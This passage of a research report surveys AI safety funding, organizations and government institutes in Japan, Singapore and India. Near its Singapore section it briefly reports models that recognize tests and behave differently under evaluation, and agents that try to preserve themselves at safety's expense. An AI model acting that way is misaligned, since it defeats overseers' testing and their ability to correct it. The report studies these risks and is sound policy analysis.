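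The visitors found that "alignment" translates badly into Japanese. Many of their hosts expected advanced AI to live in harmony with people. A senior RIKEN researcher told them that "it is obviously impossible to control a superintelligence, but living alongside one seems possible". Someone who believes this can accept most of the argument about how powerful AI will become without being worried.

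Even so, most people who answered a survey afterwards expressed urgency and concern about alignment. The organizers ran the survey themselves and had no comparable answers from before the event, so it is weak evidence that the weekend changed anyone's mind. The event also had more tangible results: two organizers from the effective altruism movement and other participants set up a Slack channel that soon had nearly 150 members, and Araya hired at least one full-time alignment researcher.

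The conference also led to the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit that Takahashi chairs and Kanai co-founded. Takahashi's slides give its founding date as September 2024, but he presented them in June 2024, so September 2023 is more likely. By mid-2024 ALIGN had about 100 active members on its Slack and was preparing what it called the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese.

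AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research, an AI company, organized the next conference, Technical AI Safety 2024, on 5 and 6 April 2024. Western visitors in 2023 had complained that they learned little, so this one had 18 research talks, with speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety non-profits. Nearly all the speakers who answered a survey thought the trip was worthwhile. But AI Safety Tokyo's *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well* (2024) reports that only 20% of attendees were native Japanese speakers. That was about 21 of 105 people, probably fewer than at the smaller event a year earlier. Simultaneous interpretation had been too expensive.

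In 2025 the conference shrank to one afternoon, on 12 April at Tokyo Midtown Tower, although its registration page, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025*, lists 169 people as having attended. *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* gives the next venue as the Examination Schools in Oxford, on 14 May 2026. Noeon remained a partner, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative joined as another, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, sponsored the event. Koskinen takes the move from Japan as a sign that the conference was good enough for Oxford and that Tokyo had no funded organizations able to keep it. Rogers's return to Britain in late 2024 may also have mattered.

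### Who paid for the early work

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Conjecture $72,827 for the 2023 conference, or about $1,500 for each person who attended in Tokyo. This early longtermist grant for Asia dates from February 2023, a month after AI Safety Tokyo began. It counts as indirect funding because Conjecture was British.

That person was Caleb Parikh, one of the fund's managers. He explained in *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on sixteen months of grants, that he knew of very little AI safety outreach to strong academic communities in Asia and wanted more of it. He could judge the Western guests, but he found the Japanese ones harder to assess because he did not know the country's AI researchers. He also had doubts about Conjecture's leadership and suspected the company might have paid for the event anyway and would spend the money it saved on something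 less valuable. He guessed that these doubts cut the grant's cost-effectiveness to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, but he still approved it.

The grant made up 0.6% of the $12.16 million the fund paid out in those sixteen months. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, so some of the money for the Tokyo conference probably came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

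The effective altruism movement in Japan was tiny, and EA Japan had about seven active core members in 2023. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which belongs to the same organization as the Long-Term Future Fund, paid for two part-time organizers, Anneke Pogarell and Masayuki "Moon" Nagai. Pogarell was also a contractor and grantee of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The translation programme described above paid for EA Japan's team of translators, though Open Philanthropy does not say how much the team received.

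Those few people held a student conference for about 30 people in March 2023, taught the first introductory effective altruism course in Japanese, ran a Japanese study group on the basics of advanced AI, and published a full translation of the movement's handbook online. Pogarell and Nagai also organized the Slack channel that followed the alignment conference. They then supported plans for a separate organization to bring people into AI safety. The channel had nearly 150 members, which is a good return on two part-time salaries if many of them were seriously interested in the field.

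Two companies, Noeon Research and Reaktor Japan, were the listed sponsors of the 2024 Technical AI Safety Conference, and EA Japan provided translation. AI Safety Tokyo has never received money from Open Philanthropy, even though Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* names it as an example of the kind of local group the funder would like to support.

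As elsewhere in Asia, Open Philanthropy did fund other causes in Japan. Its *Animal Rights Center Japan corporate campaigns 2024* (2024) records $323,066 for campaigns on behalf of pigs and chickens, and its *VegeProject corporate outreach 2024* (2024) records $300,000 to make plant-based food easier to find. Both recipients had received support before. Open Philanthropy also spent $204,009 on a trip to Ghana for Japanese policymakers, hoping that seeing health aid at first hand would make them favour more of it. Good Ventures' *Renaissance Philanthropy* (2025) lists $150,000 to help an American science charity open a Japanese office.

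These four payments total about $977,000, and none was for AI safety. The trip to Ghana is the most relevant because it was meant to influence Japanese politicians on a subject the funder cared about. A similar trip to meet AI researchers in London would have cost about a tenth of what the Japanese groups now say they need.

### What $2.1 million would pay for

Koskinen lists the Japanese groups and what each has to spend.

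| Group | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab, technical research | About 35 researchers | Almost none |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none |
| Student chapters, translators and other small groups | About 25 part-time volunteers | Almost none |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none |
| AI Alignment Network | 6 board members | Almost none |
| AGI Hub, public awareness | 4 board members | $1,250 a month, for one employee |
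| TARA Tokyo, a technical training course | 3 part-time teaching assistants | About half a full-time salary |
| Japan's AISI | About 30 employees | $56 million |

Excluding the institute, the rows add up to 104 people. The true number is probably lower, since at least one person both teaches the training course and does research with Shiba AI Lab. The groups still put on about 80 events in a year, and Shiba's researchers have presented work at two of the main machine-learning conferences.

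Koskinen estimates that the groups could use another $2.1 million in 2027. That would raise the number of full-time posts from 2.5 to 44, at about $51,000 per new post. He puts the full cost of employing a mid-career researcher in Japan at $60,000 a year, so some of the posts would have to be junior or start partway through the year. He estimates that even an entry-level researcher in the United States would cost $105,000 to $140,000 a year.

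The saving may be smaller than this suggests. His Japanese figure is an average for mid-career researchers of all kinds, but several regulars at AI Safety Tokyo have come from Google, Amazon and Rakuten, where people probably earn more. He also reports that some independent researchers find six or twelve months of grant money too insecure compared with a job at an established company or a well-paid startup.

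The $2.1 million request is large compared with what Asia receives, at roughly a third of the $6 million estimated above for all direct AI safety grants to the region in 2025. It is about 0.5% of the $409.3 million on Coefficient Giving's public lists for that year, but nearly any local group's budget would be a small share of that total, and a hundred such requests would use up half of it.

The argument for funding is stronger for people who have already had expensive training. Koskinen knows about a dozen people who came to Japan from abroad, did independent AI safety research for six months, found no funding and left the field. He has talked to about a third of the Japanese community and guesses that the real number is two to four times higher, or about 25 to 50. Some had been through well-regarded programmes such as MATS. If other donors had already paid to train them, keeping a few in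 work could cost less than training replacements. But the estimate is based on one organizer's acquaintances, and some of those who left may have been turned down for good reasons.

### Why so few grants arrive

People close to Koskinen sent off 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026. Only tiny ones, for venue fees, succeeded.

That record looks much worse than applicants could have expected a few years ago. Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. At that rate, twenty straight rejections would happen less than once in 10,000 tries. If funders now accept only one application in ten, a run like that would happen about 12% of the time. The applications were not independent, since one applicant may send much the same plan to several funders, so a few weak plans could account for many of the rejections. Even allowing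 for that, either grants have become much harder to get or funders have judged the Japanese proposals weaker than most, and the record alone can't show which.

People in Japan most often told Koskinen that grant applications fail or never get written because they take too long. The second most common reason was that people expected to need ten or more applications just to find out whether anyone was interested. Koskinen estimates that winning a Western grant takes 50 to 200 hours in total. If that includes failed applications, it is consistent with Coefficient Giving's estimate of about 20 hours for one of its investigations, since ten applications at five to twenty hours each would take 50 to 200 hours.

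Not knowing the funding options came third. Many applicants know only Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since been replaced. Some do not know that foreign funding exists. BlueDot's quick, small awards would suit several applicants, so a translated list of funders might be the easiest improvement to make.

Koskinen's fourth reason was that some plans are too vague, which often happens when a volunteer tries to turn a hobby into a job. Finally, some people cannot lawfully or practically receive foreign grants because of visa, tax or banking rules, and no Japanese organization exists that could accept the money for them.

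His solution is a Japanese non-profit for regranting. If twenty people each applied to five funders, they would write 100 applications. With an intermediary, they would write one each and the intermediary would write five on behalf of everyone, making 25 in all. Its staff would read Japanese, know the applicants and tell them what was wrong with their plans. People who cannot take foreign money directly might be able to take it from a Japanese organization. Volunteers have already started on the paperwork.

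The arithmetic is right about the effort but omits the risk. Five applications mean five decisions, and if all five funders decline, all twenty people get nothing. The new body would also have to choose between groups whose directors know each other well, and Koskinen runs one of those groups. Outside evaluators could reduce that problem, but they would bring back some of the unfamiliarity the plan is meant to remove.

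Overhead would be modest, at roughly $25,000 to $40,000 a year. A smaller budget of $426,000 would remove the worst operational bottlenecks, but he thought the organizers would then probably choose a different plan, partly because receiving so little would be a bad sign for funding after 2027. He hoped money would become less scarce after Anthropic's rumoured stock market listing.

About a year earlier, in an update written after the 2025 conference, AI Safety Tokyo described its needs differently, saying that it lacked people with time and energy more than it lacked money. It added that money can buy people's time, so the two accounts can be reconciled. But a donor might ask how many of the 44 posts already have a suitable candidate.

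### The institute with $56 million

The Japanese government launched its AISI on 14 February 2024, the third such institute in the world by Takahashi's count. Its office is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers mainly to the economy and trade ministry. According to Koskinen, the institute received ¥380 million (about $2.4 million) in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion ($56 million) in the one for fiscal 2025. The second amount is 23 times the first and about nine times the estimate above for all direct AI safety grants to Asia in 2025. Supplementary budgets are extra appropriations, so the larger figure may not reflect the institute's normal annual spending.

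The state institute had 31 staff in April 2026, some of whom also held other jobs, and a near-term target of 60. The prime minister has told it to aim for about 200, the size of Britain's institute.

None of this money goes to the volunteer groups. The institute has no grant programme, and the government funds outside research through schemes designed for companies and consortia. Koskinen also blames the institute's leaders, many of whom still work as executives at large technology companies, which leaves them little time and may divide their loyalties. Much of the staff arrived through ordinary government hiring and, in his view, has little interest in AI safety. He thinks the ministry's real goal is to attract investment in AI. His criticism may partly reflect his own failed attempts to get money from the institute, though he also credits it with making Japan a neutral party in international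 talks on AI.

State money pays at least one member of the volunteer community, though through an employer and for work the government chose. A Tokyo company has a contract with the institute and the Cabinet Office to build a system for evaluating the most capable AI models. One of the company's research engineers also volunteers for PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of such models, teaches an AI safety course to more than 20 students in Tokyo, and does research with Shiba AI Lab.

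### Whether money would help without a strategy

In a reply to the appeal for funds, the same engineer agrees that Asian AI safety groups are short of money, but argues that money helps only where a country has already decided what to specialize in. Singapore has chosen the testing and verification of AI systems, and South Korea's institute evaluates the country's own large models every six months. The engineer thinks Japan has made no such choice, so a good researcher abroad cannot tell what work there would lead to, and a decent salary in a cheap city will not make up for that. The engineer concludes that "capital allocation won't change anything at all" until Japan has a strategy.

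This argument is quite persuasive as a criticism of the government. The institute has plenty of money, and Koskinen reports that it has published guides, standards and an open-source testing tool but no evaluations of the most advanced models. The argument is less persuasive about the volunteers. Shiba's researchers already use their spare time to produce work that major conferences accept, and they could do more of it if someone paid them, whatever the Cabinet Office decided.

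The groups also have some idea of what Japan could specialize in. The organizers of the 2024 conference pointed to singular learning theory, artificial life, collective behaviour and machine consciousness as Japanese strengths that foreigners often overlook. Singular learning theory, developed largely by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is a branch of mathematics that describes how systems such as neural networks learn. ALIGN's researchers use it to identify when a language model learns a structure in its training data. Funders have more reason to choose Tokyo over Berkeley for this work than for general AI safety research.

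Koskinen partly accepts the point. If the full $2.1 million did not arrive, he would cut two research grants first, because he thinks a mix of smaller projects would make better use of what is special about Japan.

Somebody also has to persuade the government to adopt a strategy, which would take months of private meetings with officials. Nobody the engineer knows wants to do this unpaid, but some would do it for a salary, which he puts at $60,000 a year. A donor who agreed with him could pay for one such person and find out fairly cheaply whether officials were willing to listen.

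### What officials and newspapers say about extinction

Koskinen describes existential risk from AI as almost unheard of among Japanese politicians and the public, though he finds that many decision-makers are willing to learn but lack material in Japanese. In June 2024, Takahashi set ALIGN a goal of making AI safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy within eighteen months. If Koskinen is right, ALIGN missed that target. Both men say awareness is low. They have some reason to say so, because they run organizations that exist to raise it, but they also know the country well.

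The institute's output mostly fits a responsible-AI framing. It has published guides to evaluating and attacking AI systems, a handbook on data quality and comparisons with an American risk management framework. Its work on evaluating advanced models could address more extreme dangers. The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed on 28 May 2025, contains no penalties.

Japan has endorsed stronger language abroad. In 2023 it chaired the G7 and led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers that October. The code lists risks that developers should look for, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves. It doesn't mention extinction, but the worry about self-copying models is a worry about losing control of AI. Most of these items had already appeared in the voluntary commitments that American companies made at the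 White House that July, so they are much more likely to have come from Washington than from a study group in Tokyo.

The institute's growth also seems to have resulted from decisions between governments, since the prime minister's target was the size of the British institute. Members of AI Safety Tokyo have attended several events with institute staff, and the group says this put it in contact with key decision-makers. But it does not claim that this led to any policy, which a group looking for donors would have good reason to mention.

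The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the 2023 alignment conference, which led to one piece of press coverage, a *Wired Japan* report that included an interview with Kanai about the event. Kanai already ran an AI company and had agreed to host the conference before the money came, so the grant gave him an occasion to speak about alignment but probably didn't create his interest in it.

A more recent example of press coverage probably didn't depend on the Japanese groups. In 2026 a major newspaper ran a front-page story about an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, and its coverage cited Plan A, a scenario familiar to people who read about AI safety in English. The incident was newsworthy in itself, and a journalist could have found the scenario online without meeting anyone from AI Safety Tokyo.

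## Singapore: a safety hub built by government and foreign donors

Japan's state institute has little to do with the country's AI safety volunteers, but Singapore's officials publish research with foreign-funded safety groups and have involved several of them in writing a research agenda named after the country. Singapore's government was already funding work on trustworthy AI by October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out and well over two years before the first known longtermist grant to an AI safety group in the city.

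### A few dozen effective altruists and a larger AI safety crowd

*State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem* (Cuevas, jiayang et al., 2023), a directory of the region's groups, reported that volunteers had recently taken over EA Singapore from a full-time organizer. The group held monthly socials and was otherwise active mostly in a WhatsApp chat. The National University of Singapore (NUS) had a student group, and there was a separate interest group on AI safety.

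The directory gives no membership figure for Singapore. Hong Kong's group, which had two part-time paid organizers and more than 200 people on Slack, drew between 8 and 20 people to its socials, so a volunteer group in Singapore probably had a few dozen active members at most. Singapore also had several organizations with roots in the movement, but they worked on other causes, such as cage-free eggs, alternative proteins and farm animal welfare.

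AI safety events draw a bigger crowd. The launch party of the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) had 112 guests, BlueDot Impact and SASH's *AI Safety Meet-Up Singapore* had 91, and the *AI Safety Social* on 28 August 2026 had 95. Not all of these people work on safety, since the organizers also invited people who were just curious. Attendance may have stayed near 100 partly because of the size of the rooms.

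SASH held its launch party at 22 Cross Street, where Lorong AI, a government-backed space for AI practitioners, was based. The building also contains a WeWork, so the shared address is weak evidence that the government housed SASH.

### What the hub does

Miro Plueckebaum founded SASH, which launched in early 2025. He had been a product lead at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, in Beijing and Singapore, and then worked at Conjecture, the London company behind the 2023 alignment conference in Tokyo. According to *Miro PLUECKEBAUM* (SCAI, 2025), his participant page for the Singapore Conference on AI, he was dividing his time between SASH and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

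The Singapore AI Safety Hub at first offered desks, events and a community. Later in 2025 it looked for an executive director. The job advertisement, *Executive Director* (2025), offered S$120,000 to S$150,000 a year (about US$93,000 to US$117,000) for someone to raise money, start a residency for visiting researchers, bring existing training courses to Singapore and make the hub "a trusted source of advice" for governments.

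SASH's *Head of Operations* (2026), another job advertisement, says that the hub's staff grew from the equivalent of 1.2 full-time posts in December 2025 to 10 by about September 2026, and that it planned to reach 20 within a few months. The hub's programmes attract up to 6,000 applicants per cohort. It has published research with the governments of Singapore and South Korea on cyber risk and AI agents, and it has tested a leading Chinese model for dangerous behaviour. The testing team, Neo Research, is due to become a separate company.

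SASH has also built a portable device that demonstrates inference verification, the process of checking from outside what a running AI system is computing. Governments would need something like this to verify compliance with an agreement on AI, because neither side would trust the other's account of what its data centres were doing. Staff have shown the device to policymakers and AI company employees from the United States, China, Europe and Singapore.

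The hub's first research fellowship began on 21 September 2026 and was due to end on 4 December. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open* (2026) offered fellows S$5,000 a month, housing, travel and up to US$30,000 of computing power per project. Mentors came from institutions including Oxford, NUS and the Chinese universities Tsinghua and Fudan. The listed research areas included loss of control, so at least part of the hub's work fits the extinction-risk framing.

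All of this makes it harder to call SASH a local group. Plueckebaum now lives mainly in London, and the hub is registering a British charity called Seabridge AI. A count of funding by recipient location would record a donation to that charity as British, even if it was for work in Singapore.

### Who pays for it

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists the $336,000 as general support, so the hub can decide how to use it.

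The hub probably needed its fiscal sponsor, Impact Academy Limited. According to Scam.SG (2026), a website that republishes company records, the hub was registered as a Singapore company on 29 December 2025. SFF had finished its round by then, so it could not have paid that company. Another small group, AI Governance Exchange, asked donors in 2025 for about $5,000 to set up a Singapore non-profit instead of using a fiscal sponsor. Its two founders, who write a newsletter about Chinese AI, believed that a sponsor would make them an American organization and end their neutrality between China and the West.

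SFF's evaluators thought the hub could use more money than it received. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a set of suggestions for other donors, lists another $70,000 for Impact Academy Limited if the round had $5 million more to give, and $170,000 if it had $15 million more. This almost certainly refers to the hub, because SASH was the only project on the main list that used Impact Academy as its sponsor.

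Even with that addition, SFF's money could not support the hub at its present size. Ten people at $80,000 each would cost $800,000 a year, more than twice the original grant, and twenty would cost $1.6 million. The hub may pay more, since it expected to offer its head of operations $125,000 to $175,000 or more.

Someone else must be funding much of the growth. Astralis Foundation, which lists the hub as a grantee, is the obvious candidate. The size and date of its grant do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether Astralis or SFF has given more. SASH describes "various branches of the Singapore Government" as working partners and does not mention money from them.

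### What the government spends

Singapore's main body for AI governance is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital economy. In May 2022 it launched AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to test their own systems against principles such as fairness and transparency.

In May 2024, the government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AISI. The centre works on technologies that let people trust digital systems. According to the Singapore AISI, the centre runs on a grant of S$50 million (about US$39 million) dating from 1 October 2022. The grant is more than a hundred times SFF's grant to the hub, but it also covers trust technologies that have little to do with AI safety, and there is no public breakdown of how much goes to each.

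Two other schemes pay researchers directly. AI Singapore (2023), the national research programme, announced up to S$20 million for five teams in two competitions, one on robust AI and the other on discovering new materials. The defence ministry and a defence laboratory had helped launch both. In a 2025 call for research on AI agents, AI Singapore's *AI RESEARCH-GOVERNANCE* made "alignment and safety" one of three permitted themes and offered up to S$1.2 million per proposal, almost three times what SFF gave the hub.

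The largest sum is in the National AI Research and Development Plan, which the government announced on 24 January 2026. It provides more than S$1 billion over five years for fundamental research, applied research and training. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) converts this to about US$779 million. The digital ministry (MDDI)'s *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) lists four priorities for fundamental research: responsible AI, resource-efficient AI, emerging methods and general-purpose AI.

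The ministry has not said how much of the S$1 billion will go to safety. If the plan's three parts got equal shares, and the fundamental research money were split equally among its four priorities, responsible AI would get one-twelfth of the total, or about S$83 million. That would be roughly US$13 million a year, about twice the estimate above for all direct AI safety grants to Asia in 2025. The real division could be very different, and "responsible AI" may mean mostly work on bias and reliability. The S$1 billion is therefore a poor measure of Singapore's spending on safety, and an even worse measure of its spending on extreme risks.

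Officials have a commercial reason for all this, one they could have reached without any influence from effective altruism. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition" at the opening of a government conference in May 2026. She explained that Singapore cannot outspend larger countries on AI, so it hopes to attract companies and researchers by being a place where people trust the technology (Teo 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). She also announced a scheme to accredit private AI testers. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo compares AI with aviation. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but a country with a busy airport has to care whether aircraft are safe.

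### Which came first

| Date | Step | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | IMDA launches AI Verify | Singapore | No figure |
| October 2022 | Digital Trust Centre's grant begins | Singapore | S$50M |
| July 2023 | AI Singapore funds research on robust AI and materials | Singapore | Up to S$20M |
| December 2023 | First Singapore Conference on AI | Singapore | No figure |
| May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre becomes the national AISI | Singapore | Within its existing grant, as far as is known |
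| November 2024 | Agreement with Britain on AI safety | None announced | None announced |
| Early 2025 | SASH launches | Unclear | No figure |
| February 2025 | Pilot scheme for AI testing, and joint tests with Japan | Singapore and partners | No figure |
| April–May 2025 | Second conference and first Singapore Consensus | Singapore | No figure |
| 2025, month unclear | SFF recommends a grant to SASH | Jaan Tallinn | US$336,000 |
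| January 2026 | National research plan | Singapore | Over S$1B |
| May–July 2026 | Scientific exchange and revised Consensus | Singapore | No figure |
| 30 July 2026 | FAR.AI opens a Singapore office | FAR.AI | No figure |

Most of the official programme, including the conference series and the AISI, was in place before the hub existed, and the testing toolkit dates from 2022, so a 2025 grant cannot have caused it. The name "AI safety institute" probably came from abroad, since Britain and the United States had announced theirs in November 2023. A year later, Thian reported in *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* that Singapore had an agreement with Britain covering joint research and testing, and GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes joint testing with Japan. Both also suggest that other governments were an important influence.

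The hub probably also came before most of its foreign money. An AI safety interest group existed in 2023, and SASH was already running when SFF's evaluators finished their round. But SFF also made a quick early grant of $30,000, which may have mattered more than its size suggests if it arrived around the time of the launch.

The 2026 revision of the Singapore Consensus, the research agenda that came out of the 2025 conference, came after SFF recommended its grant to the hub in 2025 and after the hub began growing rapidly that December. With support from IMDA, the hub held a workshop on what the new version should say, together with the Safe AI Forum and Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing. Thirty-eight people signed up for the workshop, titled *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*. The dates make it possible that foreign money influenced the revision through staff time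 at such events, but they do not show that it changed any particular sentence.

Some donors have also followed the government's lead. In her May 2026 speech, Teo welcomed offers to fund research that the government and its guests had already prioritized in the Consensus. She did not name the donors.

FAR.AI, the Californian safety non-profit, also worked with Singaporean institutions before opening an office there. It presented a discussion paper on the security of AI agents with Singapore's Cyber Security Agency in 2025, and had worked with Mohan Kankanhalli, a professor at NUS. On 30 July 2026 it opened its first office outside the United States, which it calls its Asia Center of Excellence. *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026) gives no budget or staff numbers. SFF had recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI in 2025, but $719,000 of that was a pledge to match each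 dollar raised elsewhere with 25 cents, so FAR.AI would have to raise almost $2.9 million to collect the full amount. FAR.AI also has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to regrant to researchers. None of this money was specifically for Singapore.

FAR.AI's first announced project with IMDA from the new office tests how persuasive chatbots are and how they might affect vulnerable users. The project fits the responsible-AI framing, and the announcement does not mention extinction or loss of control. Longtermist donors pay for much of FAR.AI's work, but in Singapore the organization seems to have adapted, at least in public, to what its host wanted.

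### How official texts treat loss of control

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the first Singapore Consensus, lists technical research problems. It came out on 8 May 2025, after a conference on 26 April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Loss of control has its own subsection, the last of seven on risk assessment. The paper defines it as advanced AI coming to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. This could happen because people gradually hand over control or because AI systems actively undermine it.

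The subsection states that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, although some had used limited versions of those abilities in tests, for example to avoid being replaced. It adds that experts disagreed widely about how likely this was over the next several years. As an example of the more worried views, the document, which the Singapore government helped to write, quotes the 2023 statement in which prominent people put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

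By July 2026 the language was stronger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) stated that AI behaviour undermining human control had become "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and was an early warning of loss-of-control scenarios. Its opening guide for policymakers lists loss of control as the seventh of seven risk areas. The guide calls for clear red lines on abilities that undermine human control and for ways to tell outside authorities when companies use powerful systems internally.

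New evidence justified the change. Some models had learned to recognize tests and behave differently during them. When the testing group Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence about the model's real goals. Developers had also begun using AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Scientists with no connection to longtermist donors might well have made the same revision.

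The government says much less about this in its own statements. Teo's May 2026 speech named four main worries: trust, cybersecurity, jobs and dependence on foreign technology. She mentioned loss of control briefly under cybersecurity, as a concern experts were raising, and cited studies of AI agents that try to preserve themselves at the expense of safety. She didn't mention extinction. A few months earlier, IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* (2026) had presented safety largely as testing systems across languages and cultures.

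The speech is better evidence of what ministers think than the Consensus is, because the 2025 contributors wrote as individuals and the 2026 version describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. Singapore's government organized the discussion and published the result, which shows that it did not consider the subject absurd or embarrassing, but it has not adopted loss of control as a leading concern.

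### Who wrote the Consensus

IMDA staff helped write both versions. In 2025 two of them, Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee, were among the five writing coordinators. The other three were the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, and the researchers Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper. Wilfred had also been on the founding team of the national AISI, according to the event page *AI Governance in Singapore*.

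The 2025 document names about 106 contributors. At least 14, or about 13%, worked for organizations that SFF recommended for grants that year or that Open Philanthropy had funded. They include Plueckebaum, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, Redwood Research's Buck Shlegeris and two people from the Safe AI Forum. Eight others came from Singapore's ministries, agencies and AISI. Most of the rest were academics, company researchers or officials from elsewhere. The count of 14 is a minimum because it is based only on employers, and many academics also have longtermist grants.

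The overlap was greater in 2026, especially among the drafters and organizers. Three of the seven writing coordinators came from Concordia AI or the Future of Life Institute, two came from IMDA, and the other two were again Mindermann and Casper. The secretariat had four people from IMDA, two from Concordia and one from the Future of Life Institute. SASH had four listed contributors, up from one. Jaan Tallinn, who funds SFF's grant to the hub, was also listed as a contributor, under the Future of Life Institute.

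Many of these people were connected in more than one way. GovTech's *Building AI responsibly through guardrails and interpretability*, the programme for a government event, lists Clement Neo, who contributed for SASH in 2026, with a role at the national AISI. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum helped to write both the 2025 Consensus and the 2023 directory of effective altruist groups. The hub's founder also contributed to the Consensus, as did Malo Bourgon and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two of the six main-track evaluators in SFF's 2025 round. This familiarity probably helped the hub, though nothing suggests that anyone broke a rule.

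Authors can shape such a document in fairly ordinary ways. The 2025 subsection on loss of control gives one example of promising research, a study by Tegmark's own group at MIT of how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. Tegmark also valued the Consensus as diplomacy. He told Euronews (2025) that the Paris AI summit that February had wrongly suggested that people disagree about AI safety, and he praised Singapore's government for showing otherwise.

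Even so, the extinction statement would probably have appeared in the 2025 document without the hub or its grant. Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were on the committee that planned the document, and all three had signed the statement two years earlier. Russell had been warning in print about superintelligent machines since 2014, before the founding of his research centre at Berkeley, which later received millions from Open Philanthropy.

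## India: a large pool of researchers and few local grants

India has far more engineers than Singapore, but no Indian AI safety organization has grown the way Singapore's hub has. The best-documented AI safety grant from a longtermist funder to an Indian institution is $7,000 for a university course. Indian law makes it hard for a new non-profit to accept foreign donations. Many Indians in the field also work in the United States or Britain, where their funding counts as American or British.

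### A chat group of 360 people

The WhatsApp community for effective altruists in India had about 360 members in early 2026. *Inside EA India*, a write-up by the organizers of India's effective altruism conference, also counts about 25 active organizations, though these work on causes ranging from AI to animal welfare. Bangalore and Hyderabad had moderately active local groups, and organizers were planning meetups in Delhi, Mumbai and Chennai.

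The EAGxIndia conference took place in Jaipur in 2023, Bangalore in 2024 and New Delhi in December 2025. The organizers expected 300 people at the 2025 conference, some from other Asian countries (*EAGxIndia 2025*, 2025). The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *EAGxIndia 2026* (2026) advertises another conference in New Delhi, supported by the Centre for Effective Altruism.

AI was the most popular subject among the 60 people who answered a survey before the 2025 conference, and 58.3% of them wanted sessions on AI safety and governance. On 4 February 2026, Indian AI safety groups held an online meeting, advertised in BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event* (2026). It was probably the February event for which *Inside EA India* reports 130 registrations and 70 attendees.

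Far more people are interested in the work than can find paid positions. Among survey respondents, 54.5% said a lack of jobs and fellowships relevant to India held them back, and 47.3% cited a lack of funding circles, in which donors choose grants together. *What 300 conversations taught us about community building*, by some of the same organizers, describes a "perceived surplus of technical talent" in India. But people drift away when months pass without visible progress, especially if their friends are advancing in ordinary careers and their parents will need support. The organizers worked full-time on building the community for only one year, from February 2022 to January 2023.

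Student groups are small too. EA IIIT Delhi says its university hosted India's first effective altruism fellowship, which in this movement usually means a student discussion course rather than a paid post. Aditya Raj founded a group at the National Institute of Technology in Agartala, in India's north-east, that ran two introductory courses for 20 people each and a reading club with 10 to 15 active members.

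Raj then led a volunteer group called AI Safety India, which planned a free ten-week online course for the summer of 2025. In a Manifund funding request titled *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, the group asked for at least $6,710, or $34,210 if it was to pay its staff. It raised nothing. The smaller budget may have put donors off, since $6,000 of it was for software, including subscriptions to two competing video-call services. The course was also open to people worldwide, so a grant would have paid partly for students outside India. The group hoped to follow it with an in-person research fellowship in India, which would have better suited a donor who wanted to build the field there.

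### Which grants paid for work in India

The $7,000 went to the International Institute of Information Technology Hyderabad for a course called "Responsible and Safe AI Systems", taught by the computer scientist Ponnurangam Kumaraguru. Open Philanthropy had invited applications for courses on subjects related to its grantmaking, and it listed this one under reducing global catastrophic risks. The title would fit a course on bias equally well, so readers can't infer much from the title or the funder's label about what students learned about extinction.

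The most substantial programme in India was a two-month, full-time fellowship in Bangalore, which Axiom Futures launched in June 2024. Fellows worked on alignment with mentors from established labs and received a stipend, housing, office space and a week in London. Impact Academy had incubated Axiom Futures and seems to be the organisation that later received the Singapore hub's grant. It had also brought the Future Academy programme to India, and its staff discussed the programme at an EA Bangalore meetup.

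Impact Academy named no Indian partners for its next fellowship. Its *Call for Grant Applications*, with a deadline of 31 December 2024, listed research groups at Berkeley, in London and in Montreal, as well as FAR.AI and the British government's AISI.

| Support | Amount | Recipient of the money | Place of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's course grant | $7,000 | IIIT Hyderabad | India |
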